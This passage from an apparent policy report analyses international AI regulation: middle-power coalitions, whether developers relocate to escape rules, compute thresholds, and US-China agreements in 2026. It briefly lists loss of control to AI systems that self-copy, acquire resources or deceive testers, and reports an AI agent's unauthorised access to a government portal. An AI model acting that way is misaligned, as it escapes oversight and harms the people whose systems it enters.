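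ASEAN is not a promising example on that point. It has limited enforcement powers, and its voluntary approach has let members diverge, according to another Lowy Institute article on its approach to AI. Singapore has built testing tools, Malaysia has set up a national AI office, and Indonesia has announced plans for a regulation. The members are also divided between the American-led and Chinese-led groups. The wider region is no more uniform. Schwab and colleagues judge South Korea's approach to be as far from Japan's and Singapore's as either is from the EU's.

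Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) proposes "functional equivalence", meaning that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes. For example, the EU tries to reduce bias in AI through legal compliance, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notices to users. The Cambridge study covers 327 documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific group APEC.

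This is sensible when two governments have the same aim and each can show that its method works. It does not help much with frontier safety, because a developer under commercial pressure can skip a test that is requested but not required. The report's examples also do not all share an aim. The African Union wants control over data to prevent "digital colonialism", while APEC wants data to cross borders freely. Both positions may be rational, but a company cannot treat them as the same rule.

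A coalition based on shared regulatory goals seems more likely to work than one based on geography. The governments that joined Finland and Norway's call for controls on frontier AI already agree in principle on what to regulate. South Korea would be a natural partner because its law already applies to developers.

### Whether middle powers can bind frontier developers

The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that any of this can constrain the companies that matter. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU had the best chance but has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that cross-border rules used to succeed partly because few politicians paid attention to them, whereas politicians now pay attention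 to AI. Leicht concludes that middle powers should govern how people use AI models within their borders and stop trying to govern how developers build them.

Most middle powers already regulate how AI is used, as the study points out. Their rules mainly cover banks, platforms, public bodies and government suppliers, which they can reach without the cooperation of developers in California or Hangzhou. So Leicht is largely recommending what they already do. But rules on use come too late to prevent dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model or its escape from its developer's control.

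Middle powers do have some leverage, which Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) attributes to national strengths and alliances. Britain's most relevant strength is its testing institute. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) theorizes that because outsiders cannot easily see how an AI model works, governments come to rely on certificates and audits, and whoever runs the audits gains influence, even over American and Chinese developers. The theory is plausible, but there is little sign of it in law so far, since no testing institute outside the EU can stop a sale or order a change.

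They could also rely on the EU's enforcement powers. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, require it to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Schwab and colleagues cite a proposal that other countries collect data on serious incidents and share it with the AI Office, which could then act on an accident in Nairobi or São Paulo. The drawback is that the AI Office would decide which cases to pursue.

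How far Leicht is right probably depends on who would lose more if a developer left. In the example of the five countries, the developer would lose $1 billion and the countries would lose access to its models. If open-weight models are nearly as good, the countries lose little and their threat to regulate is credible. If a frontier model is far better than anything else, the countries' companies and cyber defences would suffer quickly, and their governments might give in first. The American order that cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 made the fear of losing access more concrete. Manthorpe describes a panic among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act.

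The objection also depends on how much a government demands. Delaying a release or retraining a model is expensive, and few middle powers could force a developer to do either. Sending a regulator the safety report already written for the AI Office, or copying another government into an incident notice, takes almost no extra work, and no developer would abandon South Korea or Brazil over it. Middle powers could adopt a compatible set of these light duties now, but any rule that would slow down or change a frontier model still needs the agreement of at least the EU, and more likely of Washington or Beijing.

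## Whether developers would move frontier work to escape regulation

AI companies often warn that strict rules will drive their work to countries with lighter ones, which OpenAI has called "regulatory arbitrage". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper sceptical of such warnings, OpenAI argued that even modest compliance requirements could undermine American national security. If developers would leave, every government would have a reason to keep its rules light, and shared minimum rules would be hard to sustain unless nearly all countries adopted them.

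No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or its training to escape an AI safety law. But Chinese companies have trained models abroad to avoid American chip controls, so advanced AI work does move when a rule is burdensome enough and the developer can do the work elsewhere.

### What a developer can move or withhold

A developer can move its headquarters or its training runs to another country, keep a product out of a market, or use a new model internally without releasing it. Each option avoids a different kind of rule.

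| What the developer does | Rules it can escape | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters | Rules for companies based in the country | Rules on selling there, and on any work it still does there |
| Moves its training runs | Rules on training in the country, such as a licence for large runs | Rules on selling there |
| Withholds a product | Rules on selling in the country | Rules on developing models there |
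| Uses a model only internally | Rules that begin with a sale or release | Rules on development and internal use |

The most important difference is between *market-based* rules, which apply to anyone who sells in a country, and *location-based* rules, which apply to work done there. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are market-based. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some commentators see the Act's scope as an attempt to stop developers from escaping regulation by moving themselves or their models. Under the Act's preamble, a developer that sells in the EU should respect EU copyright rules even if it trained the model elsewhere.

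Copyright law usually depends on where the copying takes place. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI, a London company, had infringed British copyright by training an image model on its photographs, because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The case shows that a company can keep its headquarters in a country without being subject to that country's rules on training if it trains its models elsewhere, though Stability had not moved to avoid the law.

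### When moving pays

A developer gains by moving if

saving in compliance cost > cost of moving + revenue lost in markets that close to it.

Suppose a country passes a strict safety law that would cost one developer $8 billion over five years, mostly by delaying its new models. Moving its training abroad would cost $5 billion. The developer expects to earn $40 billion from customers in the country over the same period. These numbers are illustrative. The table gives the total cost of each choice, in billions of dollars.

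| Choice | Market-based law | Location-based law |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 8 | 8 |
| Move training, keep selling in the country | 13 | 5 |
| Keep training in the country, stop selling there | 40 | 48 |

Under the market-based law, moving costs the developer $5 billion and saves nothing, because it still has to comply. Under the location-based law, spending $5 billion to move saves it $8 billion, so it moves. The country could respond by also banning the sale of models that had not passed its tests. The law would then be market-based, and the developer would have to comply despite having moved.

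The developer loses less than its full revenue from a market when it leaves, because it also stops paying to serve customers there. If its profit margin is 25%, leaving costs it $10 billion, which is still more than the $8 billion cost of complying. If its margin is below 20%, it would do better to leave. A small country brings in so little revenue that complying would cost the developer more than leaving at almost any margin. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that overly strict rules could deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risks.

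How much a rule burdens developers matters just as much. No developer would spend $5 billion to avoid a light duty such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident. Relocation is therefore a serious threat mainly to location-based rules that would slow a developer down, such as a long wait for a licence or a limit on the size of training runs.

### Evidence from pollution, tax and cars

The theory of a *race to the bottom* predicts that companies will move to places with lighter rules, and that governments will then weaken their own rules to keep companies from leaving.

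Economists have tested the first prediction most thoroughly on pollution. American counties that fail national air quality standards must impose stricter requirements on polluting factories. *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) found that failing the standards reduced the number of new polluting plants in a county by 26–45%, as companies built in cleaner counties instead. Moves abroad were smaller. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) estimated that stricter American air pollution law led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

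Clean air rules apply where a factory operates, so it can pollute in one place and sell its steel in another. The two studies suggest that such rules push some production elsewhere, especially when a company can move within the same country. A trained model is much easier to deliver than steel, because a data centre in one country can serve customers in most others. Relocation would therefore be more tempting in AI than in heavy industry if chips and power were equally easy to find elsewhere.

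Taxes on company profits fit the theory even better, because a multinational can often move its profits on paper without moving its staff or factories. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they earn abroad to tax havens. Consistent with the second prediction, the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, though competition for companies was probably not the only cause.

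David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described the opposite pattern in *Trading Up* (1995), with companies helping strict rules spread to new places. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers built cleaner cars to keep Californian buyers. Other states later adopted California's standards. German carmakers that already met American limits for their exports then supported stricter limits in Europe, where their French and Italian competitors would have to catch up.

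These findings are consistent because the rules apply to different things. California regulated the cars people bought there, wherever they were made, while air quality rules apply to the factory and profit taxes apply wherever a company can book its profits. Vogel's mechanism is closely related to the Brussels effect, and both fail when companies can cheaply make separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that Californian AI rules might influence federal ones in a similar way.

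### Threats to leave

Developers have reacted to European rules by withholding or delaying some products rather than by leaving. The best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company stayed, even though the final law includes duties for general-purpose models, and has since opened offices in several EU countries.

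OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, so moving a company's headquarters would not exempt it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, but he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic remained in San Francisco after he signed it.

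The veto is some evidence for a race to the bottom, since the governor mentioned how many AI companies his state has and was presumably worried about losing them. It also suggests that a threat to leave can weaken a law even when leaving would not exempt the company from it. The number of companies that actually leave is therefore a poor measure of how much the threat of relocation affects the rules.

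A few companies that don't develop frontier AI have moved and complained about AI rules. Palantir, a data-analytics company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026. It had cited Colorado's coming AI law in securities filings as a possible burden on its business, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Rutledge (2026), in *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, treats the filing as Palantir's explanation for the move. But companies list many possible burdens in such filings, and Palantir gave few details when it announced the move. Its first Miami address was a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). The Colorado law also covered out-of-state companies that did business in Colorado.

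Bird, a Dutch communications software company, cited regulation more directly. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, said in 2025 that the company was leaving Europe mainly because Europe lacked the environment to innovate in AI. heise's *Bird leaves EU* notes that he gave little more detail. Bird kept an office in Lithuania and, for now, its tax base in the Netherlands, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Dutch Software Firm Bird to leave Europe Due to Onerous Regulations*. The AI Act still applies to any AI systems it sells to Europeans.

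### Chinese companies that trained or moved abroad

The clearest case of large-scale training moving because of a government's rules is Chinese companies' response to American chip restrictions. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance increasingly trained their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use better Nvidia chips, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They usually leased the computing power from non-Chinese owners, which was legal because Trump had scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have prevented it.

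Chinese companies gained a lot by training abroad, because the alternative was to use worse chips. Moving cost little because other companies had already built the data centres, and they did not lose access to any market. Even so, some work stayed in China. Chinese law bars the companies from taking private data out of the country, so a model customised with a local client's data has to be trained there. DeepSeek also trained in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans.

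In May 2026 American officials confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips covers foreign subsidiaries of firms headquartered in China, wherever they operate (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Chinese firms could still rent chips that someone else owned. The November 2026 rule on exports to five countries is meant to address this kind of remote access, and the Commerce Department called it a "logical extension" of the existing controls (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the training will return to China or go to other countries. The Irish Times had already reported that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centres in the Middle East.

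In April 2025 Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, raised $75 million from an American venture firm, and the US Treasury began to examine whether the investment broke American rules on funding sensitive Chinese technology. In July Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China from 120 to 40, according to BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control*. The move allowed it to get round both the American limits on investment and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad, Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Other Chinese founders had done the same, a practice that DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* calls "Singapore-washing".

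Manus's move out of China worked for less than a year. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy the company for about $2 billion, and Chinese authorities announced a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune (2026)). In April 2026 China prohibited the deal and told the parties to withdraw from it. Manus uses other companies' models instead of training its own, so it had much less to move than a frontier developer would. If a government can block the sale of such a small company after it has left, a developer with its own data centres could expect at least as much trouble.

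### Why developers build data centres abroad

American companies are building data centres in other countries, but lighter AI rules are not among the main reasons they give. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with local and American partners. It stressed that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. The Gulf states also offer energy and capital, and the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres in return. Google said in September 2026 that it would invest €13 billion in data centres at four sites in Finland (Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). Finland is in the EU, so Google is unlikely to be building there to escape the AI Act.

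Local permits may affect where developers build more than AI law does. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) describes opposition in American communities as a bottleneck because it blocks these permits. Democrats who had promised to clamp down on data centres did well in the November elections. A company that built in Finland because an American town refused would be escaping rules about land and electricity rather than AI. It would still have to meet any duty to test its model for dangerous abilities before selling it to Americans.

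### What keeps frontier training in the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the American government could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape the government's influence completely, and so would have to take its chips, money, staff and models with it.

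Chips are the largest obstacle to moving frontier work abroad. Carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export, even if nobody sells it, and the president can tighten those controls without Congress. A leading developer would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. If the developer left its chips behind and started again abroad, the government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. The president could also use emergency powers to freeze the developer's assets and block the transfer of its model's trained parameters. Any bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to refuse the developer as a customer.

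Staff are easier to move than chips, money or intellectual property. In the LessWrong discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the essay's author accepts that employees could probably go abroad and join foreign companies, but not with enough of those other resources to keep their lead. One reader thought the investment gap alone would keep companies in the US, since venture capital reached $340 billion there in 2025 and only $58 billion in Europe.

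Redwood's case is convincing about what the government could do, but less so about whether it would. No frontier developer has tried to leave, and a move to Britain might alarm the government less than a move to the Gulf. The essay concludes that developers cannot gain leverage by threatening to relocate. This is reasonable for federal rules but not for state ones, because a company needs no export licence to move from California to Texas. OpenAI's first large Stargate data centre is already in Texas, so a Californian rule on training runs in the state would miss much of the training it was meant to cover.

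Some of these ties are loosening, but the legal ones are tightening. The Gulf and South-East Asia now have large clusters of advanced chips, local opposition makes it harder to build in the United States, and Chinese companies increasingly run their finished models on Chinese chips. On 20 November 2026, however, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said China would otherwise "take all of them" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He had not yet told his own officials, and the White House published no policy with the remark. Redwood notes that a court ruling against Trump's tariffs concerned taxes, not outright restrictions, so a tax might be harder to impose than a ban.

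Other governments have tried to attract Anthropic after its conflicts with Washington. British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second stock market listing, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. After the June 2026 order against its models, Austria asked the EU to consider hosting the company, though the minister behind the proposal did not say how this could be done and expected scepticism about whether it was possible (Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026)). Neither government offered an escape from safety rules. Austria's proposal offered legal certainty, capital and market access, and would have brought Anthropic further under the AI Act.

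### Internal use and the limits of market-based rules

A developer can avoid a market-based rule by delaying the release instead of moving. It loses sales but can still use the new model to write code and do research. The AI Act's preamble generally excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless the use is essential to a product it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

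Rules on internal use have to apply where the developer works. California's SB 53, an early example, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement is light, so it gives developers little reason to leave. A stricter rule, such as mandatory outside testing before a company uses a new model for its own research, would give them more reason to move.

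The United States is in the best position to impose such a rule, because most frontier developers are there and could not easily move their chips abroad. China has similar power over its own companies, as the Manus case suggests. The EU can set conditions for what developers sell to Europeans, but it has little control over what an American company does with an unreleased model. A shared baseline covering both the development and sale of frontier models would therefore depend mainly on the United States and China, and the risk of developers relocating would be a weak excuse for either to refuse.

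## Agreement on the most extreme AI risks

Some analysts think governments are converging on a small set of rules for the most dangerous AI models while the rest of AI law diverges. The rules of 2026 partly support this view. Governments worry about similar dangers, and several use about the same amount of training computation to define a frontier model. But much of the apparent agreement is voluntary, and neither China nor the US federal government legally requires developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks before release.

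### The claim of a narrow baseline

The fullest version of the claim is Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report that the Mumbai think tank launched in Geneva on 6 July. Its examples include the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), a note from one of the launch's co-hosts. The report finds growing attention to four extreme risks:

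1. AI could automate large cyberattacks. It could also speed up decisions in the warning systems for nuclear weapons, which would leave less time to notice a mistake.
2. AI could help people without expert training to make biological or chemical weapons.
3. Governments or groups could use AI to manipulate public opinion on a huge scale.
4. People could irreversibly lose control of AI systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deceive their testers.

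The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, another co-host, republished a *Forbes* article as *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The article describes four instruments governments are adopting in response: a shared list of risks, a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which special rules apply), testing before release, and incident reporting.

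The report itself is more cautious. It uses "essential convergence" mainly to mean something governments should bring about through a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. According to a review, Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the report concludes that AI safety governance is becoming more multipolar and is not settling on one model.

The proposed compact also goes further than the four instruments. It would add an international insurance facility, whose insurers would require safety standards before covering a risky system. It would also require a "two-key" launch for the most dangerous scientific models, in which both the developer and an independent body approve the release.

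Strategic Foresight Group has a stake in the result. Its *Existential Risks* (2026) explains that the group and the Future of Life Institute have been steering a process since January 2025 to build convergence on extreme AI risks. That is a good reason to check the claim against the rules themselves, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

The list of risks is the easiest part to agree on, but even here GCSP overstates the agreement when it says that "nobody disputes" these four. Trump's science adviser dismissed existential risk at the UN Security Council in September 2025. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that a year later Trump himself called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to help the United States. Both governments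 later softened their language.

Agreement is weakest on mass manipulation. The EU's code of practice includes it among the risks that developers must assess, but California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes committed by AI and escape from human control, and omits persuasion. An American law against persuasive AI would quickly conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, and a government that censors its own media will define manipulation differently. The proposed compact seems to allow for this, since its minimum safeguards are meant to prevent only two "ultimate dangers": irreversible loss of control and AI that enables weapons of mass destruction.

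### What six sets of rules require

The table compares the EU's AI Act with five other texts that supporters of the claim cite or could cite. The entries for China's framework and the American draft are based on GCSP's descriptions. TC260 is the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity. The "Great American AI Act" is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026.

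| Text | Compute threshold | Testing before release | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Developers must publish and follow their own safety plan | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
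| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar to California | 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| South Korea's framework act | About 10²⁶ FLOP, combined with capability and social impact | Developers must assess and reduce risks | None | Yes, with very small fines |
| China's TC260 framework | A special tier near 10²⁶ FLOP | Encouraged | "Rapid" | No |
| Great American AI Act | Comparable to the others | Not settled | Not settled | No, a draft |

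The six texts agree most in the threshold column. Five use a figure at or near 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU's is ten times lower.

There is much less agreement on testing. Only the EU legally requires developers to run adversarial tests on their most capable models. California lets each developer write its own plan, so a developer can comply by promising weak tests and carrying them out. GCSP also cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which "requires" tests for extreme risks, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, which increases its scrutiny as models improve. But these are internal policies that either organization could change without legislation. GCSP also counts Brazil among the countries that have passed laws, although Brazil's bill is still pending. The American framework for early government access to models, which GCSP calls a template for others, is voluntary and unpublished.

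China may be closer to a binding test than the table suggests. Its rules on generative AI already make companies pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public. These checks mostly concern political and other forbidden content. If the Chinese government wanted to add questions about pathogens, that would be a smaller step than creating a licensing system would be for the United States.

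Reporting rules that look similar can treat the same incident differently. If hackers copied the trained parameters of a frontier model and nobody got hurt, a developer that has signed the EU's code would have to report the theft within five days. GCSP says California's law covers model theft, but the law counts it as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer would not have to tell California. South Korea has no channel for reporting the theft. GCSP suggests a common reporting window of about 72 hours, but this would help little unless governments also agreed on which events trigger the deadline.

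Binding rules also vary widely in strength. A developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million (3% of turnover) for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. California can fine it at most $1 million per violation, and South Korea's maximum fine is far lower. The two American laws that are in force or about to take effect are state laws, which Congress could override.

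None of these rules conflicts with the others. A company that ran the EU's tests, published a safety plan that met California's rules and reported every serious incident within 24 hours would come close to satisfying all six. The rules on extreme risks therefore differ but share a common core. The world does not yet have a shared baseline, because the table lists no binding national duty for two of the three great powers.

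### Which models cross a compute threshold

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter is used in about two calculations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the model, which gives the 6.

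Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's largest Llama model of 2024, takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold and below California's and Korea's.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
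| Second example | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The last row shows how a threshold can miss an important model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so training it took about a tenth of the first example's computation. It was the basis for R1, the reasoning model with which DeepSeek nearly caught up with leading American models in January 2025. The EU can designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough. A law that relied only on a strict threshold would not have covered DeepSeek-V3.

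At the launch of *The Essential Convergence*, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, proposed an international threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, ICT4Peace reports. Countries that chose opposite ends of this range would treat a model that falls between them differently. How much this matters depends on the developer. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the leading companies will go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 months, so the higher threshold would only delay the rules for them. A company that stays a little behind the frontier and publishes its models for download could remain below the higher threshold for much longer. GCSP reports that the group wants the range reviewed as algorithms improve and combined with a capability test, and DeepSeek-V3 is a good argument for both.

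### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two countries had held official AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue.

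Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, but the official accounts differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days after it came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

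Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on television. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports that he told CNBC the two countries planned to discuss guardrails, including protocols against misuse by non-state actors. GCSP writes that the countries "would establish" such a protocol, which is a stronger claim than a plan to discuss one. Neither government had signed anything by September, as reflected in the headline of Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

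The September summit in Washington produced the year's firmest result, because both governments published nearly the same text. According to the versions that ChinaTechNews.com quotes, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

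Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick message from Washington could prevent a crisis. But no federal law in the table requires American developers to report such incidents, so Washington may not know about them. The channel would work better if both countries had binding reporting rules at home.

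The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent gave the fullest account of an agreement in another television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

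Describing the agreement, Bessent said at one point that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Both versions concern armed forces, and neither would require a developer to test a model.

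On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). These positions could be compatible, since Trump can reject global rules and still accept a few that he negotiates with Xi. Drezner would call the result a club standard. It would become a shared baseline only if the EU applied the same rules.

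The written agreements of 2026 therefore consist of a dialogue and a channel. The protocol against terrorists, the minimum guardrails and the rule on military decisions are known only from interviews and press reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, where a joint text defining an AI incident would be more useful than another warm description of their talks.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

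The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes an annual summary of the evidence on opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss it. Their mandate covers only civilian AI, not the military questions that Trump and Xi discussed.

Neither body can set a threshold or inspect a developer. The panel could contribute shared facts to a narrow baseline. If it found that a certain class of models gives beginners real help with pathogens, Chinese and American regulators could both cite the finding without appearing to follow each other. That would be useful, particularly while each country suspects the other's warnings are a trick. But experience with climate change suggests modest expectations. A UN panel has given governments an agreed account of the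 science since 1990, and emissions still rose for decades afterwards.

### Whether shared worries lead to shared rules

Sceptics argue that governments can share a fear without giving anything up because of it. Bessent lent this some support in his interview when he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both governments fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, but each partly fears them from the other, and such a shared worry can speed up a race as easily as slow it down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to chips.

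A simple example shows when shared fear of a risk is enough to make two countries guard against it. Suppose each can make its developers run a safety test that prevents harm worth 3 to itself and 3 to the other. If the time lost to testing is worth 2, a country gains 1 by testing whatever the other does, so both will test and they hardly need an agreement. If the lost time is worth 4, each country still gains 2 when both test (3 + 3 − 4), compared with 0 when neither does. But a country that skips the test while the other runs it gains 3, so each is tempted to cheat. An agreement then needs some way to check compliance, because shared fear alone will not keep both countries testing.

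Light measures against terrorists probably belong in the first group. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist obtains a pathogen, and a filter that blocks requests for help designing one is a small burden on a developer. Long delays to a frontier model belong in the second group, because the country that waits could lose its lead. The sceptics are therefore mostly right about duties that would slow developers down, but too pessimistic about lighter ones.

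Supporters of a narrow baseline reply that safety systems usually start small. GCSP points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where countries began with practical steps to reduce risk and built larger institutions later. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* adds that states recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and an ocean treaty despite their rivalries. It argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even rivals to negotiate.

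The history is encouraging, but GCSP overstates it when it says these industries didn't wait for treaties. The duty to notify other countries of a nuclear accident with cross-border effects comes from a 1986 treaty that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Aviation rules are also easier to enforce than rules for frontier AI, because a country can inspect a foreign airliner that lands there or turn it away if it's unsafe. A government can similarly inspect or block a model sold to its citizens, but not one that a foreign developer uses only internally.

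Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends an order that fits these limits. Technical experts from both governments would first exchange information on how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models, without bargaining over concessions. The governments would consider red lines and limits on releases only after rebuilding some trust. The incident channel is a natural place to begin, because a common definition of an incident and a 72-hour deadline would place little burden on developers, and each government could partly check the other's honesty by comparing the reports it received with the incidents its own agencies had detected.

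## Whether a disaster would bring rules together

Many analysts who expect little agreement on AI rules, including most respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' survey, think a disaster could change that. Similar shocks in banking, aviation and chemicals had mixed results. Governments usually agreed on common rules fastest when they already had a forum and a draft to work from. The AI incidents of 2026 have led to investigations, bills and proposals, but by early December neither the United States nor the EU had adopted a new binding rule in response.

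### How a shock at home becomes a rule abroad

The political scientist David Singer explained one way a crisis can bring countries' rules together in *Regulating Capital* (2007), a study of financial regulators. A regulator has to keep an industry safe without making it uncompetitive. After a crisis, legislators demand stricter rules, and the regulator tightens them. Domestic companies then lose business to foreign rivals under lighter rules, so the regulator asks other countries to match its rules.

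Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down American hospitals, and Congress makes developers test every frontier model for three months before release. American developers would complain that Chinese rivals could launch sooner, and Washington would have a reason to ask Beijing to adopt the same rule. But Washington could also protect its developers by banning Chinese models, which would move the two countries' rules further apart.

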